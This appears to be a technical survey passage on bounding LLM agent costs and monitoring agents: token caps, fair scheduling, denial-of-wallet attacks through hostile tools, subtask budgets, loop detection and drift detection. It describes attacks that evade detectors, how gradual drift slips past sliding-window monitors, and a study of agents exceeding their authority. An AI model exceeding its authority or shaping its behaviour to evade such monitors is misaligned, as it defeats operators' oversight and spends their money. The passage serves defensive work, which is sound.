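Detectors that recognise requests designed to waste resources could in principle make tight caps unnecessary, but they have done poorly so far. Gu and colleagues cite an attack called ReasoningBomb, which its developers tested against several detectors. It evaded those that examined the request 99.8% of the time, those that examined the answer 98.7% of the time, and those that examined both 98.4% of the time. Other detectors may do better, but an attacker can keep adjusting a request until a detector misses it. Disguising a request doesn't help against a cap, which applies whether or not the request looks like an attack.

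Many other ways of shortening answers don't set a limit. Gu and colleagues compare several. Asking a model to reason concisely shortened its answers by about 48% in one experiment, but the model can ignore the instruction and a malicious user can remove it. A method that adjusts the model's internal weights cut the average reasoning on a set of school mathematics problems from 741 tokens to 225 with almost no loss of accuracy, but an individual answer could still be much longer. Statistical stopping rules offer a guarantee only under certain assumptions. Only a limit that the running system enforces, such as a token cap, sets a definite maximum. The other methods are still useful for reducing normal costs, and a cap is less likely to cut off shorter answers.

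The work a cap limits depends on where the cap applies. An output cap limits the work of writing an answer, because each output token takes one step, but it doesn't limit the work of reading the input. Similarly, a database query that returns only ten rows may have to sort a million first. Capping the rows returned reduces what the agent has to read but does little to reduce the database's work. Limiting that work would require a cap on query time or on the number of rows examined.

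Gu and colleagues give an example of this from driving systems. The SlowTrack attack makes the cameras' software track large numbers of objects that aren't there. A defence called TrackShield limits how many objects enter the compute-heavy matching step. That limit alone cut tracking time from 139.90 milliseconds to 12.62. In a different tracker, the limit worked as designed but the system was still far too slow, because another compute-heavy step ran before the limit and took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds that tracking needed under attack.

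A cap on the tokens in each call doesn't cap the total, because an agent could keep every answer under 16,000 tokens and still make 500 calls. Caps also affect honest users, particularly those with difficult tasks that need long answers.

### Sharing a busy service

A busy service can also use these charges to decide whose request to handle next. If a model server handles requests in order of arrival, a customer who sends 200 long requests at once can make everyone else wait. Handling an equal number of requests from each customer wouldn't help much, because requests differ so much in size.

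*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter, which keeps a running total of the weighted input and output tokens each customer has received. When the server has room, the scheduler takes the next request from the waiting customer with the lowest total. It adds output tokens as the model generates them, so it doesn't need to know the length of an answer in advance. When a customer returns after a break, the scheduler raises their total to the lowest among those waiting, so time away doesn't give them a large advantage. Sheng, Cao and colleagues proved that the difference in service between two customers who always have requests waiting stays within a fixed bound.

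Fair scheduling limits how much one customer can delay others, but it doesn't limit spending, so a looping agent can use the whole server if nobody else is waiting. Agyemang and colleagues' scheduler instead sorts tasks by priority, then runs the one with the lowest estimated token use first. This finishes short tasks quickly, but a steady supply of them could keep a long one waiting indefinitely.

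Some commercial services have dropped request counts from their quotas entirely. In Bedrock's main service, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have only token quotas, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*. The data platform Databricks still counts requests per hour, along with input and output tokens per minute. Databricks reserves output capacity from the customer's cap before admitting a request, according to Microsoft's documentation for the platform.

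Per-customer quotas don't protect a service from someone with many accounts. Gu and colleagues describe an experiment with a system that passed difficult cases from a small local model to a shared one. A token bucket for each source protected logged-in customers but didn't limit the total traffic from a flood of fake identities. Adding one bucket for all sources together cut the time taken by the slowest 1% of honest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the system then refused 52.1% of legitimate anonymous requests, up from 2.8%.

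### OWASP's advice on unbounded consumption

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a widely used list of the ten main security risks in applications built on language models. The 2023 list included "Model Denial of Service", which covered attacks that overload a model. Sauter's *Beyond DoS* explains that the 2025 list replaced this with "Unbounded Consumption". OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines the new category as letting users run a model excessively and without control. The category includes overloading a model, running up a company's bill, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet", and copying a model by collecting its answers.

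The 2025 entry on unbounded consumption ranked tenth. For rate limiting, it advised restricting the number of requests from each source, and it separately recommended timeouts, limits on input size and monitoring of resource use. OWASP (2026) released the next edition on August 3. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's account of the changes, reports that unbounded consumption rose to sixth. The entry now emphasises that an attacker can cause very expensive computation at almost no cost, especially with reasoning models and agents that use tools. According to Invicti, the new advice is that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, and it adds token-aware cost controls, spending caps and automatic cut-offs for individual agents.

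The higher rank doesn't show that such attacks have become more common. The 7,714 incidents OWASP analysed for the new edition count for only a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners decides the rest. Invicti attributes this entry's rise to its new emphasis on cost. The change in advice is better supported, because the cost of a single request varies widely. Eilon Cohen, quoted on the new list by the security company ReversingLabs, recommends budgets for each user and session, and limits on an agent's steps and tool calls.

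## Bounding the cost of a whole run

A run can be ruinously expensive even if every call in it is modest, because the program sends earlier tool results back to the model at each step. Suppose the starting prompt has *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T*. The first call has *P* input tokens, the second has *P* + *T*, and the *n*th has *P* + (*n* − 1)*T*. Over *N* calls, the total input is

*N* · *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*

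Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, use this formula to explain how a hostile tool can run up an agent's bill. It leaves out the model's own messages, which the program also resends, so real totals are higher. With a starting prompt of 2,000 tokens and results of 3,000, a run grows like this:

| Calls in the run | Input of the last call | Total input | Cost at $8 per million tokens | Cost with caching |
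|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29,000 | 155,000 | $1.24 | $0.33 |
| 20 | 59,000 | 610,000 | $4.88 | $0.91 |
| 40 | 119,000 | 2,420,000 | $19.36 | $2.79 |

Forty calls use almost 16 times as many tokens as ten. The last column assumes the provider caches all repeated text and charges the usual tenth of the price for it. Even with caching, forty calls cost more than eight times as much as ten. No call exceeds 119,000 tokens, so a gateway that checked only the size of each call might not flag any of them.

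A large result also costs more the earlier it arrives. If the first of 40 calls fetches a 30,000-token report, the next 39 calls all include it, which adds 1.17 million input tokens. If the 39th call fetches the report instead, it adds only 30,000.

### What to do with old results

One remedy is to stop resending old results, but the agent may still need them. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on 12 tasks with each of two model providers. The first kept every result in full, the second replaced each old result with a short note of where it came from, and the third replaced it with a summary of its facts, which a fixed program wrote without calling a model.

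On tasks where each result repeated the important facts so far, keeping every result cost 21.2% to 35.9% more than the other policies. On tasks that needed a separate record from each step, agents succeeded 2 times out of 12 with each provider when old results were deleted, compared with 10 and 11 times when they were summarised. Summaries therefore look like the better choice, although the sessions were so small that the typical saving was about a hundredth of a cent. The summarising program also has to pick out the facts that matter, which is easy for an invoice number and a price but much harder for a long exchange of emails about a disputed delivery.

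### Attacks and accidents

Anyone who controls a tool that an agent already uses can exploit this growth. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with a test harness called DoW-Bench, after "denial of wallet". It gives an agent an ordinary task and a tool that an attacker controls, then records the token counts the provider reports at each turn. Across 243 runs on six model families, the researchers divided each session's total input by the input of its first call. The highest ratio was 14,293, while harmless sessions reached at most about 209.

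The dollar amounts were small despite the high ratio. Each session opened with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens, which kept the first call small. Among the 69 attack sessions with a listed price, the median cost was 72 cents and the highest was $3.40. The most expensive harmless session cost 2.5 cents. An operator would hardly notice one $3.40 session, but if an attack reached 1% of the invoice company's 10,000 daily runs at that price, it would cost $340 a day.

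Much larger losses have occurred without any attacker. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, taken from public reports about 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. One user reported about €2,000 of unintended spending. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code because of a loop in the step that condenses long conversations. In a third project, a component meant to track a run sent up to 2 million tokens in one call.

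Khan also included 47 related entries, such as requests for spending limits that a project lacked, and sorted all 110 by cause. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27. Wrong or missing cost reports accounted for 22, growing input for 13, and sub-agents spending from the same budget at once for 11. These counts are rough because two people who sorted the entries separately often disagreed. Developers often fixed the faults within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it.

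The catalogue shows that ordinary faults can cause serious overruns, but not what share of overruns are accidents. Khan searched public bug reports for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", and a company that had been attacked might never file one. To check part of this bias, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without those search terms and found similar problems in 12, although only one person judged the cases.

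A defence that looks only for malice would miss these accidents, while a budget covers both.

### Four limits on a run

Many agent frameworks let users limit the number of steps, but this is a poor substitute for a budget because it ignores how much each step costs. Khan reproduced a retry loop under a spending cap of about half a cent. With step limits alone, spending reached as much as 1,395% of the cap. Tools that added up the cost after each call let one excessive call through before they stopped. Reserving the money before each call, as in the previous section, kept spending under the cap.

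*Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a pipeline in which three agents, a researcher, an analyst and a writer, divided one budget. In 50 trials, their shares never added up to more than the total. But one agent with a share of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it, which suggests that the check came after a call rather than before it.

Zhang and colleagues combine limits on steps and spending with two on the input itself. Their program checks four rules each time it is about to send tool results back to the model:

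| Rule | What it limits | Moderate setting |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Input tokens, per turn and per session | 20,000 and 50,000 |
| D2 | Growth in input since the previous call | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first call's input if growth also exceeds 2,000 |
| D3 | Tool turns in a row, calls per turn and calls in total | 5, 3 and 15 |
| D4 | Money spent so far | $0.10 |

D2 usually acts first, because a very long result makes the next input jump in size. D1 stops an input that has grown large through small additions. D3 limits how many times the input can grow, and D4 covers long answers, which cost money without immediately making the input jump. D4 stops only the calls that follow a breach, so the call that exceeds the limit still goes through.

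Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks under strict, moderate and relaxed settings, and the rules stopped all 123 replays. Because a recording can't adapt to a defence, they also constructed seven sequences using full knowledge of the thresholds. Several kept their growth below D2's limit, but another rule stopped them. The most expensive of the seven had cost 10.5 cents when it was stopped. In live tests, the rules stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next model call, and the other two hit a size limit at the model provider.

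On harmless work, D2 raised false alarms in only 2 of 1,050 runs, and a plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens per input raised none. But the ceiling acted later, after an attack had incurred an average of 26.1% of its cost, compared with 5.1% for a slightly adjusted version of D2.

Few public tools contain anything similar. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 repositories of servers and connection software for the Model Context Protocol and found code for at least one kind of limit in only 71, and none had all four. This is weak evidence about how well operators protect themselves, because the limits belong in the program that runs the agent, and the scan covered the tools the agent connects to.

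### Long honest runs

Fixed limits can stop harmless work as reliably as they stop attacks. The forty-call run above would break the moderate D1 rule at its sixth call, when its total input reaches 57,000 tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' test, D3 interrupted all 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. They then changed D3 so that the limit on consecutive turns depended on growth in the text the agent carried forward. The revised turn limit interrupted none of the 60, but the 10-cent cap still stopped seven.

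It's hard to know how far to raise the cap. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* examined eight models on 500 coding problems and found that the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more on average than the one that used the fewest. Experts' estimates of difficulty were little help. Of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models' own forecasts had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and all the models underestimated how many tokens they would use. The wording of a task also affects usage. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the plain task descriptions that raised token use also increased the number of turns an agent needed to succeed by 16.4%.

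However, when an agent tried the same coding problem four times, accuracy peaked at a moderate cost and then levelled off, and the most expensive attempts repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. A cap set somewhat above the usual cost of a particular kind of task might therefore stop few runs that would have succeeded, but a single cap for every kind of task would stop the hard ones.

Zhang and colleagues instead raise the budget as the agent makes progress that a program can verify. A run starts with a limit of 10 cents. The limit rises to 13 cents once the host (the program that runs the agent) has confirmed 7 of 10 milestones, and to 16 cents once it has confirmed all 10. Statements by the model or its tools don't count as confirmation.

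The spending rule was tested on 24 workflows, and each one was run again under a fixed 10-cent cap. D1 to D3 were switched off so that nothing else differed.

| Result on 24 workflows | Fixed cap | Budget that grows with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Completed correctly | 13 | 22 |
| Stopped by the cap | 9 | 0 |
| Failed because of a tool | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost per run | 9.9 cents | 11.3 cents |

Total spending per correctly completed workflow was 18.3 cents under the fixed cap and 12.3 cents under the growing budget. The fixed cap wasted money by stopping runs that were nearly done.

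The experiment used one model from one provider, and the order of the runs affected the result. With the fixed cap, 4 of 12 workflows finished when it was tested first and 9 of 12 when it was tested second, by which time the provider had probably cached more of the text. With the growing budget, 11 of 12 finished in either order.

The comparison also mixes two changes, since the growing budget was both conditional and larger. A fixed cap of 16 cents might have completed just as many honest workflows. The conditions help in bad runs, where they limit an agent that achieves nothing to 10 cents instead of 16. Whether that is worth the work of defining milestones depends on how common bad runs are. A hostile tool that lets the agent make real progress would also unlock the extra money.

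### One budget for each subtask

Chen and colleagues apply verified progress to every part of a run. In their system, Bounded Autonomy, the host loads a fixed plan of subtasks before the run starts. For each subtask, the plan sets the permitted tools, the subtasks that must come first, a token budget and a completion test that the agent can't see.

At the invoice company, one subtask might be to match an invoice to an order. The host would check the order database itself, and if it found a valid match, it would mark the subtask complete and open the next one. A success report from the agent or the word "completed" from a tool would not be enough.

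The host also replaces the conversation from a finished subtask with a short summary that it builds from structured fields, which limits the quadratic growth in input tokens. If the forty calls above formed four subtasks of ten calls each, they would use about 620,000 input tokens plus the summaries, roughly a quarter of the original 2,420,000.

As described earlier, each subtask receives its budget only once, however often the agent restarts it. The budget therefore has to be large enough for honest work. Chen and colleagues set it from harmless runs in four steps:

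1. **Work out what each subtask needed.** This is more than the tokens it used, because the gateway reserves the most that each call could use. Suppose a subtask makes three calls, each of which reserves 20,000 tokens and uses 5,000. It uses 15,000 in total, but before the third call it has spent 10,000 and must reserve another 20,000, so it needs a budget of 30,000.
2. **Find a typical high value.** Take the largest need in each task, then the level that covers 95% of the tasks.
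3. **Test that value on other tasks.** Divide the tasks into five groups, calculate the value from four of them and measure how far tasks in the fifth exceed it. Repeat this for each group, then add one of the largest excesses to the value.
4. **Set the budget.** When a subtask starts, take the larger of this figure and the reservation for its first call, and add 2%.

With *n* tasks, the third step uses the excess ranked 0.95(*n* + 1) from the bottom, rounded up, which is the 58th for 60 tasks. A task the agent fails to complete counts as an infinite excess, so three failures among the 60 would leave no usable budget. With fewer than 19 tasks, the required rank doesn't exist. The method therefore suits routine work that an agent nearly always finishes. Even then, Chen and colleagues say their adjustment carries no statistical guarantee. They calibrated separately for each model and type of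 work, so an operator who changed models would have to collect new runs.

### Recognising a loop

A budget bounds the cost of a loop, but it is better to stop the loop before the budget runs out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four ways to recognise one. The simplest is a maximum number of steps, such as 25, but this also ends long tasks that are going well. A program can also check whether an action and its result exactly repeat one of the last few, whether consecutive actions mean nearly the same thing, or whether the agent has made progress in the last several steps.

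These checks give different results for two agents that each make 40 database lookups. One matches 40 invoices to 40 orders. The other looks up the same missing order 40 times, changing the spelling of the supplier's name slightly each time. An exact comparison misses the second agent because no two of its lookups are identical. A comparison of meaning catches it but may also flag the first, whose lookups are nearly alike. Only the progress check separates them, since the first agent has recorded 40 new matches in the database and the second has recorded none.

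Chen and colleagues' gateway combines several of these signals. It standardises each call's arguments, then examines recent calls, their results and any confirmed changes in the business data. The gateway stops the subtask when the number of identical calls, repeated errors or steps without progress reaches a preset threshold. The check uses no model, so it adds no model tokens, and text in a tool result can't override the decision to stop.

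The limit must also cover the whole loop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches agents' source code for repeated model calls without an effective limit. The program examined 6,549 public projects and reported 74 possible faults. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. That is under 1% of the projects, but the program detects only faults visible in the code and may miss others.

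In one confirmed case, an assistant published by NVIDIA called its model again whenever the answer came back empty. Each retry added a message asking for a real answer, so the input kept growing, and nothing limited the number of retries. Only the model's output could end the loop, and Hou and colleagues don't count such an exit as a bound. They also point out that a limit inside one agent doesn't help if an outer program keeps restarting that agent.

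### A recovery pool that never refills

If a subtask stops when its budget runs out, a hostile tool can block the work by making the agent exhaust that budget. But if the agent got a new budget after every interruption, the attacker could cause interruptions to get more tokens.

Bounded Autonomy avoids this with the shared recovery pool described earlier, which is never refilled. In the experiments, the pool held 10% of the run's total, so a run with 1,000,000 tokens could use 900,000 for ordinary work and 100,000 for recovery. All the subtasks shared three recovery attempts, and failed attempts counted toward that limit.

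Before a recovery attempt, the host stops ordinary work and settles the cost of any calls in progress. It then checks what the interrupted actions did. If the agent was sending a payment when the connection failed, the host checks the payment system before it allows a retry, because the retry could pay the supplier twice. If the host can't establish what happened, it doesn't let the agent repeat the action. The recovery attempt starts a new conversation built from confirmed facts, without the tool results that the host withheld.

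Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 simulated customer-service and similar tasks. The comparison agent had the same plan of subtasks but no verified progress, budgets or recovery. On harmless tasks with the Qwen3.8-Flash model, both agents completed 76%, and their token use differed by 0.2%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the protected agent completed 86%, compared with 83% for the other agent, and used 1.4% fewer tokens. The controls therefore did little to hinder normal work, at least with budgets fitted to that work.

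They then tried three kinds of attack at several strengths. These are the results for Qwen at the greatest strength:

| Attack | Tokens per task, unprotected | Tokens per task, protected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% |
| Unwanted text added repeatedly | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% |
| Repeated false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% |

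The reduction for timeouts was small partly because the attack was weak. Four false errors raised the unprotected agent's token use by only 22% over a normal run, which left little to save. Under the strongest version of the repeated-text attack, the protected agent completed fewer tasks than the unprotected one (43% against 57%). Under the timeouts, the protected agent completed slightly more (48% against 43%).

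Recovery accounted for most of the success under attack. Averaged over all strengths, the protected agent completed 55% to 64% of its tasks, depending on the attack, but only 21% to 31% with recovery switched off. Without a way to resume, a strict budget would therefore have let an attacker who wanted to waste money stop most of the work instead. Recovery used 19% to 39% of the pool, so the 10% share was more than enough on average.

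The attacks followed fixed scripts and didn't adapt to the budgets, so a determined attacker would probably do more damage. The experiment also compared the full system with having no budget, but an operator would want to know how much it improves on a single generous cap for the whole run, which takes an afternoon to set up.

The guarantees depend on the agent being unable to bypass the gateway, and on nobody having compromised the host, the gateway or the sources of confirmed progress. Someone also has to write the plan and the completion tests in advance. That is reasonable for matching invoices or changing airline bookings, where a database records whether the work is done. It would not work for a task whose steps become clear only as the agent works, because the agent can't add subtasks with their own budgets.

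### When nobody can check progress

Suppose the invoice company asks an agent to find out why disputes with suppliers have risen. No database shows whether the answer is right, so the company can't use a completion test. A good investigation may also include ten steps that produce nothing, which rules out a milestone budget.

One possibility is to ask the agent to estimate the remaining cost. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five leading models, then replayed them and asked the same model at each turn to estimate how much more the task would cost or declare it impossible. The models were too optimistic. On runs that ended in failure, they still put feasibility above 70% after using 60% of the budget, and most warnings came in the last fifth.

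Stopping a run when the model declared its task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs. It also ended some runs that would have succeeded, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This could help with an honest agent that is stuck, but it offers little protection if someone has hijacked the agent, because the text that keeps the agent working can also affect whether it declares the task impossible.

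A model's internal signals may reveal trouble sooner than its behaviour does. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. In a crafting game, stopping runs that the classifiers predicted would fail saved up to 60.2% of the generated tokens, while aiming to let 90% of the eventually successful runs finish. With a target of 95%, the saving fell to 45%. A detector using only the agent's behaviour was barely better than chance in the first round and became useful around the third or fourth, by which time over a third of the runs had ended.

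Ruan and colleagues tested small models on a game and a simulated shop, so the savings may not carry over to long office tasks. Most companies that rent a model from a provider also can't read its activations. Losing up to one successful run in ten may cost more than the tokens saved, particularly if a person then has to do the work.

Predicting failure is also a weak security measure because a wasteful run can succeed. Gu and colleagues note that attacks on computing time often leave the answer unchanged, so a monitor that checks answer quality may miss them. An agent might explain the supplier disputes correctly after reading 2 million tokens of unnecessary text.

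A separate program can often check facts during a run, even if nobody can verify the final answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents, using AI tools to annotate them. In most of these runs, the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the run if an agent had used it. In a third of the runs, the agents noticed a problem but never repaired it. At the invoice company, a checker could compare an agent's statement that a supplier has no open orders with the database result from six steps earlier. This could stop an investigation that rests on a false premise, though it wouldn't show that an investigation is going well.

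For the rest, the operator has to rely on a fixed cap and a person's judgement. When the budget runs low, the agent can return its partial findings, and whoever set the task can decide whether they justify more money. The first cap can be modest because reaching it doesn't destroy the work. However, each new run starts with a fresh budget, so an agent whose behaviour changes slightly every week could stay within budget on every run.

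## Detecting slow change in an agent's behaviour

To notice slow changes that a per-run budget misses, the operator has to compare an agent's current behaviour with its baseline, the record of how it normally behaves.

Rules that judge one action at a time can't detect slow change in an agent's behaviour, as Fernandez (2026) proved in *From Admission to Invariants*. The proof compares two sequences of permitted actions, one normal and one not. At the invoice company, the first might be 100 database reads of which two return bank details, and the second 100 reads of which 26 do. The rules permit every read, so their output is the same for both sequences, and no calculation on that output can tell the sequences apart. The theorem partly restates its own assumption, since it covers only controls that ignore the mix of actions. Still, it means adding more rules of this kind would not reveal the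 change.

### What a baseline records

The gateway's call records contain what the operator needs to build a baseline. Four kinds of feature cover most changes worth noticing:

| Feature | How to record it | A change it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tools | Share of calls that read, query, send or pay | The agent sends more emails |
| Order of calls | How often one type of call follows another | Payments now come before the order check |
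| Data touched | Share of reads that return bank details, number of different suppliers | Reads of bank details climb from 2% to 26% |
| Cost per task | Median and 95th percentile of model tokens per invoice | The same work takes longer runs |

The categories determine which changes are detectable. If the company counted all database reads together, the increase in reads of bank details would not change the mix of tools.

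Proposals differ on how many features to track. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) lists 12, including the order of tool calls, the length of answers and how often people have to step in, and combines them into one score between 0 and 1. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) starts with two, tool calls and transaction outcomes, and tests each separately. An extra feature can reveal another kind of change but also adds another chance of a false alarm, so Marín and Chaudhary make each test stricter as the number of tests grows.

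A combined score can hide a change in one feature. In Rath's formula, the choice of tools makes up a twelfth of the score. If an agent switched to entirely different tools and nothing else changed, the score would fall from 1 to about 0.92, still above the alarm threshold of 0.75. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) avoids this by keeping a separate total for each group of features and acting on the highest total.

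### Choosing the period and the comparison

The baseline period should include the ordinary cycles of the work. Invoices pile up at the end of the month, so a baseline from two quiet weeks would make every month-end look suspicious. Eight weeks would include at least one month-end, and the company could then compare each month-end with earlier ones. A longer period captures more of the normal variation, but it delays monitoring and makes an unnoticed change more likely to be included in the baseline.

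The number of calls in a baseline matters as well as the number of weeks. Rath builds the baseline from only the first 20 interactions of each workflow. If an invoice agent sends an email in 5% of its calls, there is a 36% chance that 20 calls contain no email, and every later email would then count as new behaviour. In *Recursive Governance*, a framework for financial institutions, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) ask for at least 500 samples of an agent's reasoning before certifying a baseline for the riskiest agents.

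One agent may also need several baselines. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a set of controls developed mostly at the bank Barclays for agents in operation, keeps a separate baseline for each goal. Otherwise, an agent that matches invoices in the morning and chases late suppliers in the afternoon would appear to change every day at noon.

The company could also compare each agent with a group of agents that have the same task, the same software version and customers of similar size. If only one agent in a group of 50 changes its behaviour, the cause probably lies with that agent or its customer, whereas a change in all 50 probably has a shared cause, such as a new model. Comparing agents within a group can't reveal a change they all share, so the company also needs each agent's own history.

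A new agent has no history from which to set a baseline, so Wang and colleagues borrow one from agents with similar goals where it exists, start with cautious thresholds and refine them as data accumulates. The invoice company could do the same and also require approval for sensitive actions, such as bulk reads of bank details, during the first month.

When an agent's model changes, a detector needs a new baseline for it, as it would for a new agent. Dubey fitted a detector to healthy runs by an agent using a small model, Qwen2.5, then applied it to an agent using Llama 3.1 for the same tasks with the same tools. The detector did no better than chance at ranking failing runs above healthy ones, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey recalibrated it on healthy Llama runs, it ranked a failing run above a healthy one 88.5% of the time.

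A baseline also describes only what an agent did, whether or not that was acceptable. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "drift" differently, to mean agents exceeding their authority within a single task. The rate of overstepping barely varied between repeated trials. Among tasks in which an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in roughly 83% to 86% of attempts. A baseline would record this steady misconduct as normal. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the baseline runs against the agent's permissions before the company adopts the baseline.

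### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

Suppose that during the baseline period 70% of an invoice agent's calls read records, 25% run database queries and 5% send emails. Ten weeks later, the shares are 55%, 25% and 20%. The usual measure of the difference between two such mixes is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

where *qᵢ* is the share of each type of call in the baseline and *pᵢ* is its share now. For this agent, it comes to

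0.55 ln(0.55/0.70) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.25) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.05) = −0.133 + 0 + 0.277 ≈ 0.145

The score measures the average evidence per call that the agent now follows the new mix. It is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms, and two identical mixes score zero. At 0.145 nats per call, 20 calls give 2.9 nats, which favours the new mix over the old one by a factor of about 18.

The measure has two awkward properties. It depends on the order of the two mixes, so swapping them here gives 0.10 instead of 0.145. It also becomes infinite as soon as the agent uses a tool that never appears in the baseline, even once in a thousand calls. The Jensen-Shannon divergence fixes both problems by comparing each mix with the average of the two, *M*:

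*J* = ½ *D*(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q* ‖ *M*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. For the invoice agent it is 0.029. Fernandez applies it to the mix of tools, and Wang and colleagues apply it to the types and order of an agent's actions. For quantities such as response time and resource use, Wang and colleagues use the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether recent values tend to be higher or lower than earlier ones.

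Even when an agent hasn't changed, neither divergence will be exactly zero in practice, because a sample of calls never matches the baseline exactly. With three types of call and a sample of *n* calls, the Kullback-Leibler divergence will average about 1/*n* by chance, and will exceed 3/*n* about one time in 20. For 1,000 calls a week, those figures are 0.001 and 0.003. Real noise is larger because the calls within a run depend on each other, so the operator should measure it by drawing whole runs at random from the baseline period.

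The sample used to set the threshold must be the same size as the sample being tested. If the company took the threshold of 0.003 from weekly samples and applied it to single days of 100 calls, an unchanged agent would exceed it on about three days in four. Narayanan and Nagaraj found a similar problem in a simulation of 17 agents. A common method of setting the threshold flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk group, and the false alarms disappeared when the calibration followed the same procedure as the real test.

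A divergence measures the size of a change, but not its direction or whether it matters. An agent that sends fewer emails than before also scores above zero. The operator should check which action's share changed, and may want a separate test for the few actions that could do serious harm.

### A baseline that updates itself

Many monitoring systems compare the latest period with a recent one, because then nobody has to maintain the baseline. This works for sudden changes and fails for slow ones. If the invoice agent's mix moves by the same amount each week, the two comparisons look like this:

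| Week | Read / query / send | Divergence from original baseline | Divergence from previous week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5 / 25 / 6.5 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 67 / 25 / 8 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 62.5 / 25 / 12.5 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 55 / 25 / 20 | 0.145 | 0.001 |

With 1,000 calls a week, comparing against the original baseline reveals the change by the second week, when the distance is 0.008, well above the noise threshold of 0.003. The weekly comparison stays below the threshold throughout because its baseline moves with the agent. Its ten values add up to only 0.012, less than a tenth of the real distance.

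Fernandez simulated slow change using a program rather than a language model. The program chose among six tools for 300 steps, and from step 50 its preferences moved gradually from safe tools to riskier ones that were still permitted. Rules that checked single actions were never triggered. A score that compared the last 30 steps with the program's earlier behaviour rose to 0.388 at step 261, then fell to 0.270 by the end as the changed behaviour became part of the baseline. A second score, which used a fixed baseline from the first 50 steps, kept rising.

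The simulation supports freezing the baseline, but Fernandez's frozen score took more than 200 steps after the change began to reach its alarm level of 0.20. The score was already 0.15 over the first 50 steps and only 0.22 over the last 50, so the alarm level was close to both. In a further test, Fernandez ran an agent built with a standard framework, but a program with preset probabilities, not a model, chose the tools. Over six runs, the detector raised an alarm an average of 126 steps after the drift began.

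### Adding up small changes

A frozen baseline shows how far an agent has moved, but a daily check may still miss a small change because ordinary variation hides it. The cumulative-sum test, which Page introduced in 1954, handles this by carrying small excesses forward from day to day:

*S* = max(0, *S* + *x* − mean − *k*)

Here *x* is today's value, the mean comes from the baseline, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total *S* grows on days when *x* is above mean + *k* and shrinks on other days, but never below zero, so a long quiet spell can't offset later misbehaviour. The test raises an alarm when *S* reaches a limit *h*.

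Suppose the invoice agent makes 100 calls a day and normally sends five emails. The company sets *k* = 1 and *h* = 10, so it adds *x* − 6 each day. Then the average rises to seven emails a day. Ten typical days might go as follows:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails per 100 calls | 7 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Total *S* | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

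No single day looks alarming, but the total passes 10 on the tenth day. An average day now adds one to the total, so the average delay is also roughly ten days. A plain limit that raises an alarm on any day with 12 or more emails would take about three weeks, because an agent that averages seven emails a day sends 12 or more on only about one day in 21.

The comparison is fair because the two rules raise false alarms about equally often. With daily checks, each rule would flag an unchanged agent about once every eight months, which across 50 agents means one false alarm every few days.

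The allowance determines which changes the test catches fastest. A common choice is half the rise that the operator wants to detect, so a rise of two emails gives *k* = 1. A larger *h* makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. To catch falls as well, the operator runs a second total with the signs reversed. A fall in order checks before payment would matter more to the invoice company than a rise in emails.

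*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains why Page's test has lasted so long. Every detector has a minimum possible delay at a given false alarm rate, and Page's test approaches that minimum as false alarms become very rare. This result assumes the operator knows how the data behave before and after the change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classical methods for setting the alarm limit need a simple or known distribution before the change, which is impractical for the text that goes into and out of language models. Counts of emails or payments come much closer to meeting this requirement, so they suit the test better than measures of how an agent writes.

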